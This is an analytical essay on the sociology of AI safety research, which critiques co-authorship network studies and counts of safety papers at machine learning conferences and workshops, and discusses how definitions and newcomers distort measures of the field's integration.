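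The students concluded that AI safety is more a "trading zone" than a unified field. The historian of science Peter Galison used this term to describe how theoretical and experimental physicists cooperate despite working in different cultures. In the students' version, institutions from different sectors exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining autonomous. Joint papers are evidence for only part of this, since author lists don't show who paid for the computing power.

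### Why nearly everyone is connected

Each paper connects all of its authors, and the 200 papers average at least nine authors each, since they have 1,815 between them. In Newman's data from the late 1990s, only high-energy physics, with its big experimental teams, had author lists of about that length, and computer science papers averaged 2.2 authors.

When author lists are this long, very little overlap is enough to connect everyone. Suppose 200 papers have ten authors each, and every paper after the first shares just one author with an earlier paper. The network then has 10 + 199 × 9 = 1,801 authors, close to the real number, and all of them are in one component, even though nine of the ten authors on each later paper are new. With two authors per paper, connecting everyone would require one of the two authors on each later paper to have appeared on an earlier one.

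The search method adds to the effect. Searching for a prominent researcher's work normally finds papers they wrote, and these automatically join the same component as any of their papers already in the collection.

The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of a close community. One could check this by randomly reassigning the same authors to the same papers, keeping the length of each author list and the number of papers per person unchanged. The resulting network would probably connect almost everyone too.

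The students tried to stop papers with many authors from dominating the network by giving each tie a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. They call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula has no square root. He used 1/(n − 1), imagining that a scientist divides their time equally among their n − 1 co-authors. Each author's ties from one paper then add up to exactly 1, however long the list. With the square root they add up to √(n − 1), so long papers count for more:

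| Authors on the paper | Ties | One author's total, 1/√(n − 1) | One author's total, 1/(n − 1) | Whole paper, 1/√(n − 1) | Whole paper, 1/(n − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 7 | 1 | 175 | 25 |

The choice of formula cannot affect the 95%, because a weak tie connects two people just as well as a strong one. It could affect the betweenness ranking if the students used the weights to find shortest paths, but they do not say whether they did. Newman treated the length of a tie as the inverse of its weight. Under his formula, a tie from a 50-author paper is 49 times as long as one from a two-author paper. With the square root, it is only 7 times as long, so more of the shortest paths would run through papers by large teams.

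Neither formula is a good measure of who knows whom on a paper with a very long author list. Newman points out that a physics paper with 1,000 authors contains 499,500 pairs, who are unlikely to all know each other. *The relationship between acquaintanceship and coauthorship in scientific collaboration networks* (2011) also gives more weight to small and repeated collaborations, but it studied a research centre where 391 people wrote 608 papers, which rarely had more than six authors. In the safety network, 1,815 people wrote 200 papers, so most of them probably appear on only one.

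### Do people who change employer hold the field together?

The students report that 60% of authors above the 75th percentile have several affiliations, but only 10% of all 1,815 authors do. These figures can't both be right if the group above the 75th percentile is a quarter of all authors. That group would have about 454 people, and 60% of them is 272, which is more than the 181 who make up 10% of all authors.

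The likely explanation is that most authors have a betweenness of zero. Anyone with a single paper does, because their co-authors are all directly linked, so no shortest path between them runs through that person. If more than three quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the group above it is everyone with a betweenness above zero. The two percentages are consistent only if this group has no more than about 300 people.

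That makes the finding much less striking. An author needs at least two papers both to have any betweenness and to show a change of affiliation. Suppose 270 authors had two or more papers, all 270 had some betweenness, and 165 of them had changed affiliation. Those 165 would make up 9% of the network and 61% of the authors above the 75th percentile, as in the study, even though changing affiliation had no effect on whether a repeat author had any betweenness.

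The students report that the pattern holds whatever threshold they use. However, people with many papers tend to have higher betweenness and also have more chances to list a new employer. A fair test would compare people who changed employers with people who wrote the same number of papers but didn't change employers.

Researchers who move between sectors plausibly still connect them. Johannes Treutlein, for example, took part in a safety fellowship in 2022 under Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI. He went on to a PhD at Russell's centre in Berkeley, and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. His co-authors from different stages would be two steps apart in the co-authorship network, even if they had never met.

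But a connection of this kind may also be years out of date. Dario Amodei was at Google when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, with researchers at Stanford and Berkeley. He now runs Anthropic. Any Anthropic paper in the collection that lists him as an author therefore links the company's staff to those universities through work from 2016. The students combined eleven years of papers, whereas Newman used a five-year window, partly to keep the network roughly constant.

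Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) also report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities, even though academics constantly move to company labs and back. They make this observation in a footnote to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* and give no number. For the paper, they collected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

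One can get a rough idea from their other figures. Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among institutions by their share of the authors, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The ratio of divided to undivided papers shows how much of the authorship was in-house:

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, undivided | 383 | 795 |
| Safety papers, divided by authorship | 255 | 438 |
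| In-house share of safety authorship | 67% | 55% |
| Other generative AI papers, undivided | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Other generative AI papers, divided | 1,272 | 3,140 |
| In-house share of other authorship | 59% | 51% |

(Strauss and colleagues label the second set "all" generative AI papers, but their totals add up only if it excludes the safety papers.)

Companies therefore did a somewhat larger share of their safety research in-house than of their other research, though outsiders still supplied about a third of the authorship. Some of those outsiders worked at non-profits or other companies rather than universities. On the other hand, Strauss and colleagues gave every author a single affiliation, and chose one of their eleven institutions wherever possible. A professor at a university outside the eleven who also worked at DeepMind would count only as DeepMind staff. This rule hides some of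 the contact between sectors, including contact through the people whom the students identified as links.

### What the 0.087 measures

If random pairing led half of all ties to connect institutions of the same type, an assortativity of 0.087 would mean that about 54% actually did. That is very little separation, but the figure excludes papers written within a single institution, because an institution has no tie to itself.

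Suppose a company publishes ten papers with four authors each. Its staff write nine of them without outside co-authors, and two of its staff write the tenth with one person from each of two universities. These papers add three ties to the institution network, two of which cross between sectors. If no pair writes together twice, they add 60 ties to the author network, four of which cross between sectors.

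This may be why the students found distinct clusters of academic and company authors but almost random mixing between institutions. An assortativity coefficient for authors would better test whether companies are insular, but the students do not report one. The low coefficient for institutions, 0.087, also fits poorly with the "trading zone". Dense clusters of similar institutions, with bridges between them, should produce a clearly positive coefficient. The students argue that they would not expect such clusters in a unified field, but 0.087 is closer to what a unified field would produce.

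A single paper could distort the ranking of universities. A paper with authors from 30 universities creates 435 ties among them and could raise the rank of all 30. The share of each institution's papers that have an outside author would be a simpler measure. A low rank also doesn't imply little influence. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

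The coefficient of 0.087 for sector is also consistent with Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics, because they divided people by topic. For example, safety researchers might have 100 ties, of which 25 join two university authors, 25 join two company authors and 50 join one of each. If ethics researchers had another 100 ties in the same proportions, and nobody worked across the two topics, the coefficient would be 0 for sector and 1 for topic.

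### Fellowships and affiliations

In the discussion under *What holds AI safety together*, one reader suggested that universities might look central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Fellows at MATS, a prominent example, do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London under an established researcher, and many stay for a further 6 to 12 months. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people had taken part since late 2021 and produced more than 220 papers, more than there are in the students' whole collection.

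When a PhD student on a MATS fellowship writes a paper with a mentor at Anthropic, the paper links a university to a company if the student lists their university as their affiliation, and a non-profit to a company if they list MATS. If they list Anthropic, their host, the paper creates no link between organisations. MATS features a 2023 study of how language models flatter their users that has a MATS fellow among its 19 authors, many of them Anthropic staff.

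The students agreed that they might be crediting universities with work done in a setting closer to industry. They said they would check how common this was and look for a way to mark mentors and fellows in the network.

Non-profits complicate other studies too. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) put companies in one group and all other institutions, including non-profits and government bodies, in another. By that rule, a paper by Redwood Research and Anthropic would count as a collaboration between academia and industry, even if nobody from a university had worked on it.

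### A canon chosen by insiders

Several readers thought 200 papers were too few. One estimated that adding everything listed by MATS and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another proposed a much larger collection with looser standards, to see whether the results changed. The students agreed that this would be an important check and planned to do it eventually. They had considered a keyword rule, but feared it would misrepresent a fragmented field whose members come from many disciplines.

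A third reader objected that the collection reflects what a few insiders treat as canonical, and noted that *Concrete Problems* alone has about 5,000 citations. The students replied that every hand-picked sample is opinionated, which was why they had asked for help, and invited suggestions for balancing theirs. They had considered using citations but found them harder to interpret than co-authorship.

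The objection matters most for the ranking of institutions. Two of the four reading lists came from universities and may have favoured academic authors. A canon also consists of famous papers, and the students searched for prominent researchers, which could partly explain their finding that a few "superstar" academics are unusually central. Obscure safety papers, such as one by two PhD students, are the most likely to be missing, though they might show how ordinary researchers collaborate.

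### Is safety different from the rest of AI?

The students had no comparison field, so they could not tell whether the pattern was specific to safety research. They said they wanted to add one and were considering another area of computer science, blockchain research, or work on making AI more capable. They thought the last would make a richer story but a less independent comparison, because it is so close to safety research.

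Research on AI in general offers a partial comparison. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025. They found that universities and companies collaborated much less in every major subfield than they would have if authors had mixed at random.

The baseline matters because larger teams are more likely to be mixed by chance. If 20% of authors worked at companies, 32% of random two-person teams would include both company authors and others, compared with 89% of random ten-person teams. The exact level is uncertain because Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to classify institutions, and the three models they first tried classified 86 to 91 of 100 hand-checked papers correctly. The researchers later added a second step that used email addresses.

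Maganur and Kejriwal included papers written entirely within one company, which the students' institution network ignores. That difference alone could explain why safety, at 0.087, appears more mixed than AI as a whole.

Yamauchi and Katsurai studied 20,549 papers from 2010 to 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Of these, 1,919 (9%) had authors from both of the groups they compared. The share rose from about 2018 until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Academics led most of the joint papers, so universities' prominence in the safety network may be normal for AI research.

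No study appears to have measured co-authorship between safety researchers and general machine learning researchers. The students' network cannot be used to measure it because, like Roytburg and Miller's, it leaves out its authors' papers on other subjects. A good start would be to collect everything else published by the 1,815 authors on the students' list and count how many of their other co-authors have never written a safety paper.

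## Safety papers at mainstream machine learning conferences

Safety researchers who seldom write papers with ML researchers can still publish at the same conferences. To get a paper into NeurIPS, they have to persuade ML reviewers, and the paper may then reach people who never read the Alignment Forum.

*Whose Safety?*, which Silva and Serena Oduro released in November 2026, contains the most detailed count of safety papers at these conferences. They collected the 69,290 main-track papers published at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Four cover ML or AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover NLP, and three cover ethics.

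| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers grew about 13-fold. In 2025 the number of safety papers overtook the number of ethics papers, which was 1,213.

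The ML and NLP conferences published 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers and 97.5% of all papers in the collection. The high share of safety papers at these conferences is not strong evidence of integration, because almost the same share would have appeared there if safety papers had been distributed at random.

Silva and Oduro counted safety papers to support their argument that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed. They also argue that the dominant definition of safety treats racism as a matter for ethicists. Only eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

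### How reliable the labels are

A DeepSeek language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or everything else. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model was instructed to keep borderline papers in safety or ethics. It labelled 3,172 papers as safety.

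In a second stage, Silva and Oduro used a related model with longer instructions to assess how central the safety concern was to each paper. They dropped the papers in which the concern was a side note, which left the 2,182 papers.

They then ran a model from another developer on samples of the papers and compared its answers:

| Decision | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
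| Keep the paper as safety or ethics, or drop it | 98% | 0.89 |
| Choose among the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Decide whether the concern is central enough | 85% | 0.46 |
| Choose the broad topic within safety or ethics | 85% | 0.83 |

The third decision is the least reliable. The kappa of 0.46 implies that the two models would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, because most papers passed this test.

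One of the two researchers also judged the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original label in 29 of 34 disputes about whether the concern was central, but in only 12 of 30 about whether to keep a paper at the first stage. In the other 18, the first stage had kept a paper it should have dropped, a mistake the second stage is meant to catch. Nobody looked for papers that both models got wrong.

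The uncertainty about the second stage affects how large the growth looks. In every year, the share of papers labelled as safety at the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share. Silva and Oduro conclude that the trend is sound, and both series do rise by about six points. But the first-stage share must have grown roughly fourfold, from 2–2.5% in 2020 to about 8% in 2025. The 13-fold increase in the final share depends on a strict second stage that left only 34 papers in 2020.

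### Which safety topics reached the main track

Each safety paper received one main topic:

| Main topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacks on models) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training, such as learning from human feedback | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness of language models and agents | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
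| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Other | 81 | 3.7% |

The three most common topics make up 72% of the papers. The topics that most concern the safety community are near the bottom of the list, with 28 papers in total. They are models that hide their aims (scheming), tests for dangerous abilities, ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage (control), and AI help with biological weapons.

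Twenty-eight is probably too low for these conferences as a whole. Silva and Oduro left out the special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for dangerous abilities would fit. They could also have counted an interpretability paper written to help detect scheming only as interpretability, rather than safety. Still, even several times as many papers would be a small part of the total.

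Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about 19 to over 400. Over the same period, work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%.

The number of agent foundations papers at these conferences changed little, from six in 2020 to eight in 2025, but their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Silva and Oduro write that the topic "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share.

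The low starting point for interpretability is odd, because the collection includes the conferences where researchers in the older NLP tradition published. The classifier probably didn't count most of their work as interpretability, since its instructions put linguistic analysis in the class for everything else. Some of the later growth in safety papers may therefore come from NLP researchers relabelling their work as mechanistic.

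### Did the safety community arrive, or did its topics spread?

Silva and Oduro recorded each paper's topic but not its authors, so their figures are consistent with two explanations. Members of the safety community may have started submitting to conferences work that they would once have posted only on a forum. Or ML researchers with no link to that community may have taken up its topics because language models had become the main thing to study.

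Newcomers must have written most of the 1,282 safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025. The conferences accepted only 320 safety papers from 2020 to 2023, and their lead authors would have had to lead about four papers each in 2025 to account for the total. But these newcomers could be long-standing forum authors, established ML researchers or new PhD students.

The topics suggest that ML researchers took up much of the work for reasons other than concern about existential risk. Any company with a chatbot needs to know how users can get around its safeguards and how to train it to behave. Topics that matter mainly to people who expect AI systems to deceive or overpower us hardly appear. Toner and Acharya's citation clusters showed a similar pattern around 2021.

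The abstracts support the same conclusion. About 37% of them describe no harm, and 94% of the papers rely on automated metrics, the usual evidence in ML. Neither figure is conclusive, though, because a safety researcher who wants ML reviewers to accept a paper has good reason to report benchmark scores and avoid mentioning catastrophe.

Interpretability is the area where the two groups are most likely to have come together. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe mechanistic researchers moving from forums to ML conferences, and the timing of that move fits the rise. There is no comparable account for red-teaming.

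Author names would help settle this. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels, and someone could then check how many of the 2025 safety papers' authors had posted on the Alignment Forum, how many had earlier papers on ordinary ML topics, and how many of the safety papers had an author from each group. Only the last count would be direct evidence that the two communities were working together.

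### Broader definitions give a flatter trend

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, May 2026) also counted safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main NLP conferences, aiming to show that researchers neglect two risks of relying on chatbots, addiction and loss of skills. It searched titles and abstracts for words such as "harm", "risk", "jailbreak", "toxic", "fairness" and "factual", and found about 600 safety papers in 2022 (9% of all papers) and over 2,000 in 2025 (12%).

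They could not check thousands of results by hand. They narrowed the search terms after looking at the results, and they say they care more about general trends than exact numbers. "Risk" is an especially awkward keyword because in machine learning theory it means a model's expected error.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics about AI, has a third count. It covers papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, again found by keyword, and has a separate line for security and safety. That line rose from 168 papers in 2020 to 276 in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. The report gives no shares for this line, but one can estimate them by dividing by the number of main-track papers that Silva and Oduro list for the same conferences:

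| Count | What it includes | Around 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | Papers mainly about the safety of highly capable systems | 0.7% (2021–22) | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Papers with words for many kinds of harm | 9% | 12% |
| Stanford HAI | Papers with words for security and safety | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The number of safety papers has risen a lot in all three counts, and both sources with yearly figures show a jump between 2023 and 2024. The counts differ on whether safety's share of conference papers has grown. It has not grown in the estimate from Stanford HAI's data. Responsible AI as a whole has also stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019.

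A change in what researchers attack and defend could explain much of the difference. Silva and Oduro count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. Suppose the same hundred researchers each write one paper a year about attacks. In 2020, 95 of the papers are about image classifiers and five are about language models, and by 2025 the numbers are reversed. Under the narrow definition, the number of safety papers would be 19 times as high in 2025 as in 2020, while under a broad one it would not change.

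The number of papers on language models has grown quickly at large AI conferences. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from papers at five of these conferences, including one on computer vision. They found fewer than 340 papers a year on language models up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

The number roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, while the number of safety papers Silva and Oduro counted increased eightfold. The two studies cover different conferences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that safety research grew faster than the subject it depends on.

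Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers by title to compare their labels with Roytburg and Miller's broader ones. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro put 31% under reliability and 32% under general ML. Some of the general ML papers used safety vocabulary in another sense, such as "conservative" reinforcement learning, which avoids actions that its data do not cover. Across all the matched papers, including those on ethics, the two studies agreed on 97% at FAccT, an ethics conference, but on only 37% at NeurIPS.

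The narrower definition also includes papers the broader study missed. Only about 680 of the 3,172 papers Silva and Oduro first labelled as safety appear among the matched papers. This is partly because the older study lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, and partly because it began with a keyword search, which could easily miss an interpretability paper that never mentions safety. Adding Silva and Oduro's reliability class to their safety class would therefore not reproduce the older count.

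Safety's share of research at ML conferences in 2025 thus ranges from 4% to 12%, depending on the definition. The increase in safety papers and the shift towards language models are much more certain. Whether safety's share has grown depends on whether protecting an image classifier and protecting a chatbot count as the same field.

No one seems to have counted the safety papers at the 2026 conferences yet. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not published their proceedings. The number of safety papers will almost certainly rise, since ICLR accepted 1,653 more papers in 2026 than in 2025, an increase of 45%, according to its fact sheet. Safety papers there could increase by nearly half without making up a larger share of the conference.

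The conferences' own subject labels don't reliably identify safety papers either. In a list of accepted ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, one paper in the safety subject area is about detecting AI-generated images. Another paper, on aligning language models with conflicting human preferences, has "AI Safety" among its keywords but is listed under large language models.

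### Safety workshops since 2016

Before safety papers were common in the main track, researchers presented them at workshops, which are smaller, single-topic meetings attached to the big conferences. In *CfP* (2016), Steinhardt invited papers for Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, an ICML workshop in New York that June. The workshop was about how to be confident that a system would keep working when its inputs changed, for example because someone was trying to fool it.

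Steinhardt and four other academics, from Berkeley, Cambridge, Toronto and Stanford, held another edition of the workshop at NeurIPS in December. NeurIPS's official description, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, gives self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples and presents the subject as reliability engineering.

One of the sponsors was CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk. It described the same event as a workshop on AI safety with 29 papers, and said it supported such meetings because they "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". A conference report published by the Future of Life Institute classed two other events at NeurIPS that year as near-term safety, and noted that this one also covered long-term problems. ML researchers and people worried about existential risk could attend for different reasons.

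By the narrow definition, the main tracks of ten conferences had only 34 safety papers in 2020, hardly more than the 29 at this single workshop four years earlier. CSER probably defined safety more loosely, but a count that starts with the main tracks in 2020 makes the contact between the two communities look newer than it was.

Later organisers were more open about alignment. The workshop returned to ICML in 2017, and *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists game theory and cognitive science among the fields it hoped to attract. The same year, Steinhardt, Krueger and others ran a NeurIPS workshop, described in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, on systems that "hack" their reward function and on how to make systems pursue what their users intend. Krueger later complained about unpublished safety research in *Publish or perish*. In 2019, *Safe Machine Learning* announced an ICLR workshop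 on both the faults of current systems and those that might get worse as systems became more advanced.

By 2026, many workshops covered safety topics. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) lists 44 workshops chosen from 247 proposals, including ones on mechanistic interpretability, technical AI governance, pluralistic alignment (aligning AI with people who disagree) and the safety of AI agents. For its December meeting, NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals, including ones on agent safety and security, the foundations of language model security, and making interpretability a rigorous science.

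The number of safety workshops is a poor measure of interest, however, because the organisers select for variety, so a topic could become far more popular without getting any more workshops. Neu and Paquette received at least 60 proposals with some version of "agentic AI" in the title and accepted only a handful, to leave room for other subjects.

According to a description on ICML's website for 2026, one workshop will bring "the AI safety community" together with people who work on policy and on AI for the good of society. Its organisers evidently still regard safety as a distinct community, even at an ML conference. But the gap they wanted to close was between people who study individual models and people who study models' effects on society, and both groups presumably include ML researchers.

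### Work outside the main track

Workshop papers are mostly missing from the counts, and adding them would be difficult. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place at NeurIPS in 2025 and moved to ICML in 2026. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* describes the workshop as non-archival, meaning that its papers don't count as formally published and can be submitted elsewhere. It accepts unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main conference. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, an ICLR 2026 workshop on interpretability, robustness and safety, is also non-archival. Simply adding workshop papers to main-track papers would count some of them twice.

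Some safety meetings are separate from the conferences. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* took place on the two days before NeurIPS 2025. It was part of a series that brings prominent ML researchers together with people from companies and governments to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Its timing made it easy for people travelling to NeurIPS to attend, but counts of conference papers would not include it.

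Leaving out such meetings makes the two communities look less connected than they are. Silva and Oduro also exclude preprints, journals and company reports, and they did not collect forum posts. These omissions can make the communities look more connected, because they remove much of the safety research that never reaches an ML audience. There could be a lot of work on control and scheming in those places, even though the conferences included only 16 papers on it.

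The 6.4% figure is the share of conference papers that are about safety, not the share of safety research that gets into the conferences. Measuring the second share would require starting with a sample of safety research, for example a year of Alignment Forum posts and company safety reports, and checking how many later became conference papers. If few did, safety could be a fast-growing topic at NeurIPS while most of the safety community's own work remained outside it.

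## Why more ties need not mean a smaller gap

Safety papers have multiplied at ML conferences, and NLP and safety researchers now write about interpretability together. A full count would probably show more ties between safety and mainstream ML researchers than in 2020. But an increase would mean that the two communities had moved closer only if five other things were true:

1. People who already worked on safety have formed new ties, so the increase does not come only from newcomers who brought their ML contacts with them.
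2. Ties have increased by more than the growth of the safety field would produce by chance.
3. "Safety" covers the same kind of work at the end of the period as at the start.
4. The collection of papers captures the same part of each community's work throughout.
5. A tie still means that one researcher knew of another's work.

### Newcomers

Imagine 100 established safety researchers who have 10% of their co-authorship ties with mainstream ML researchers. Then 900 people move into safety from ML, keep their old colleagues and have 80% of their ties with ML. If everyone has the same number of ties, the share for the whole field is:

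0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 73%

The field's share has risen from 10% to 73%, but the established researchers are as separate from ML as before. Newcomers can also hide a real change. If the established researchers' share rose to 30%, but 900 newcomers who trained inside the safety community had a share of 10%, the field's share would be only 12%.

| | Established researchers, before | Established researchers, after | Newcomers | Whole field, after |
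|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers arrive from ML | 10% | 10% | 80% | 73% |
| Newcomers train inside safety | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |
| Everyone works with ML | 10% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The change in the total has two parts:

change for the field = change among established researchers + newcomers' share of ties × (newcomers' figure − established researchers' later figure)

This gives 0 + 0.9 × 70 = 63 percentage points when the newcomers come from ML, and 20 + 0.9 × (−20) = 2 points when they train inside safety.

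The first case narrows the gap if the worry is that ML experts never check safety research, since 900 people with ML colleagues do much to solve that problem, but it doesn't help forum authors who don't know the ML literature. It would also help to know whom the newcomers work with inside safety, because if they write only with one another, the field contains two separate communities.

A similar effect has occurred in computer science as a whole. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, compared the authors who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 with those who did so in 2025, dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors:

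| Authors | Number | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Active in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
| First posted after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returned after missing 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Everyone (calculated from the rows above) | – | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Authors active in both years raised their output by 41%, but the average across all authors stayed flat because two thirds of those in 2025 were newcomers, who wrote much less.

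A similar study of safety would start with everyone who had written a safety paper by 2020. It would compare the share of their ties to ML researchers then and now, and count newcomers separately. The study would need career histories, because a newcomer to a list of safety papers may be an ML professor with twenty years of publications. About three quarters of the newcomers in the arXiv data had already published elsewhere. Li and colleagues found this by linking author records across databases, using shared identifiers and a model that compared publication histories.

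Following the same people over time describes only those who keep publishing. More than half of the people who posted papers in 2021 posted none in 2025. If safety researchers with few ML contacts are more likely to stop publishing, those who remain may be the ones who were already building such contacts. A filter that drops everyone with a single paper, like the one Roytburg and Miller used, can also remove many newcomers.

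### Growth

Suppose that everyone chose co-authors at random, and that safety researchers made up 0.5% of authors in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, the same as safety's share of papers in Silva and Oduro's count. The share of safety researchers' ties that were outside safety would have fallen from 99.5% to 93.6%, because there would be more safety researchers to choose from. This fall would make the community seem slightly more closed.

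By contrast, the share of an ML researcher's ties that lead to safety researchers would rise from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ties between the two groups would rise from about 1% to 12% of all ties in the network. If the total number of ties also nearly tripled, as the size of the conferences did, the number of ties between safety and ML researchers would rise about 35-fold, even though nobody had become more interested in working with the other group.

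Ties therefore have to be compared with the number expected by chance. The assortativity coefficient r makes such a comparison, but it can still mislead when a group grows. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, studied a model in which two people from the same group are more likely to be tied than two people from different groups, by a fixed factor. Suppose this factor is four, and only the size of the safety field changes:

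| | Safety is 0.5% of authors | Safety is 6.4% of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' ties outside safety, random mixing | 99.5% | 93.6% |
| Safety researchers' ties outside safety, factor of four | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Assortativity coefficient r, factor of four | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Adjusted coefficient, factor of four | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The preference for one's own group is the same in both columns, but r is about ten times as high in the second. Karimi and Oliveira found signs of this problem in real data on computer scientists. Between 1980 and 2010, women's share of a co-authorship network rose from 11% to 21%. The adjusted coefficient for gender stayed at about 0.15, but r rose from 0.04 (0.06 in the paper's table) to 0.10, which on its own would suggest that men and women were increasingly writing with their own gender.

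Calculating the adjusted coefficient involves dividing the share of ties between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes, then applying the usual formula. For safety in 2020, the share of ties within the group would be divided by 0.005 × 0.005, which is the same as multiplying it by 40,000. A single paper with a long author list could then change the result a lot.

*Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey of such measures, also recommends the adjusted coefficient for groups of unequal size. But both versions of r can be zero when one group favors its own members and the other favors outsiders, so a study should also report separate figures for safety and ML researchers.

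### Relabelling

The meaning of "safety" can change while everyone keeps the same co-authors. Suppose each of 100 safety researchers has ten co-authors, one of them in mainstream ML. Another 50 researchers fine-tune language models, which means training already trained models further to change their behaviour. Each has two co-authors who also work on fine-tuning and eight elsewhere in ML. None of these 50 has written with the safety researchers.

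If people start calling fine-tuning "alignment", the researchers who do it count as part of the safety field, which grows to 150 members. Of the members' 1,500 links to co-authors, 500 now lead to mainstream ML, 100 from the original members and 400 from the newly counted ones. The share of links to mainstream ML rises from 10% to 33% without any new collaboration.

Relabelling can also make the gap look wider. If the people newly relabelled as safety researchers are the ML researchers who already worked with the safety community, their joint papers count as papers within safety rather than as collaborations between the two fields.

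Fine-tuning is a realistic example, because many ML researchers do it just to make chatbots more useful. Silva and Oduro used the same definitions for every year, but that does not remove the problem. Under their rules, two colleagues who switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots would be reclassified as safety researchers while keeping the same co-authors.

A table of authors and papers does not distinguish a researcher whose work has been relabelled as safety research from one who has moved into safety from ML. One way to tell them apart is to apply both a narrow and a broad definition of safety research to every year. A broad definition that includes all robustness research would count the two colleagues as safety researchers throughout, so their change of label would not affect the trend. An increase in ties that appeared only under the narrow definition would probably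 come from relabelling.

### Forum posts and unpublished company work

Some safety research never becomes a conference paper. Navaie, summarising an ethnography of the safety community, says its members interact through forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. This contact rarely produces an author list, so a study of publications would mostly miss it.

Leaving out forum posts can make the two communities look closer than they are. Suppose half of safety researchers publish at conferences and have 40% of their ties with ML researchers, while the other half post only on forums and have no ties with ML researchers. If both halves have the same total number of ties, the true share of ties with ML researchers is 20%, but a study of conference papers alone would find 40%.

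Omitting the forums can also hide contact between the two fields. An ML researcher may write a post with a safety researcher or discuss one at length in the comments, and a post may cite many ML papers. If the same people later submit joint work to a conference, the study will count their existing tie as new.

Company research can also distort the result in both directions. Safety staff may work every day with colleagues who train the company's models, but if the company keeps this work secret, a study will miss the ties and overstate the separation. A drop in visible ties after about 2022, when DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their limits on publishing, could therefore be due to secrecy.

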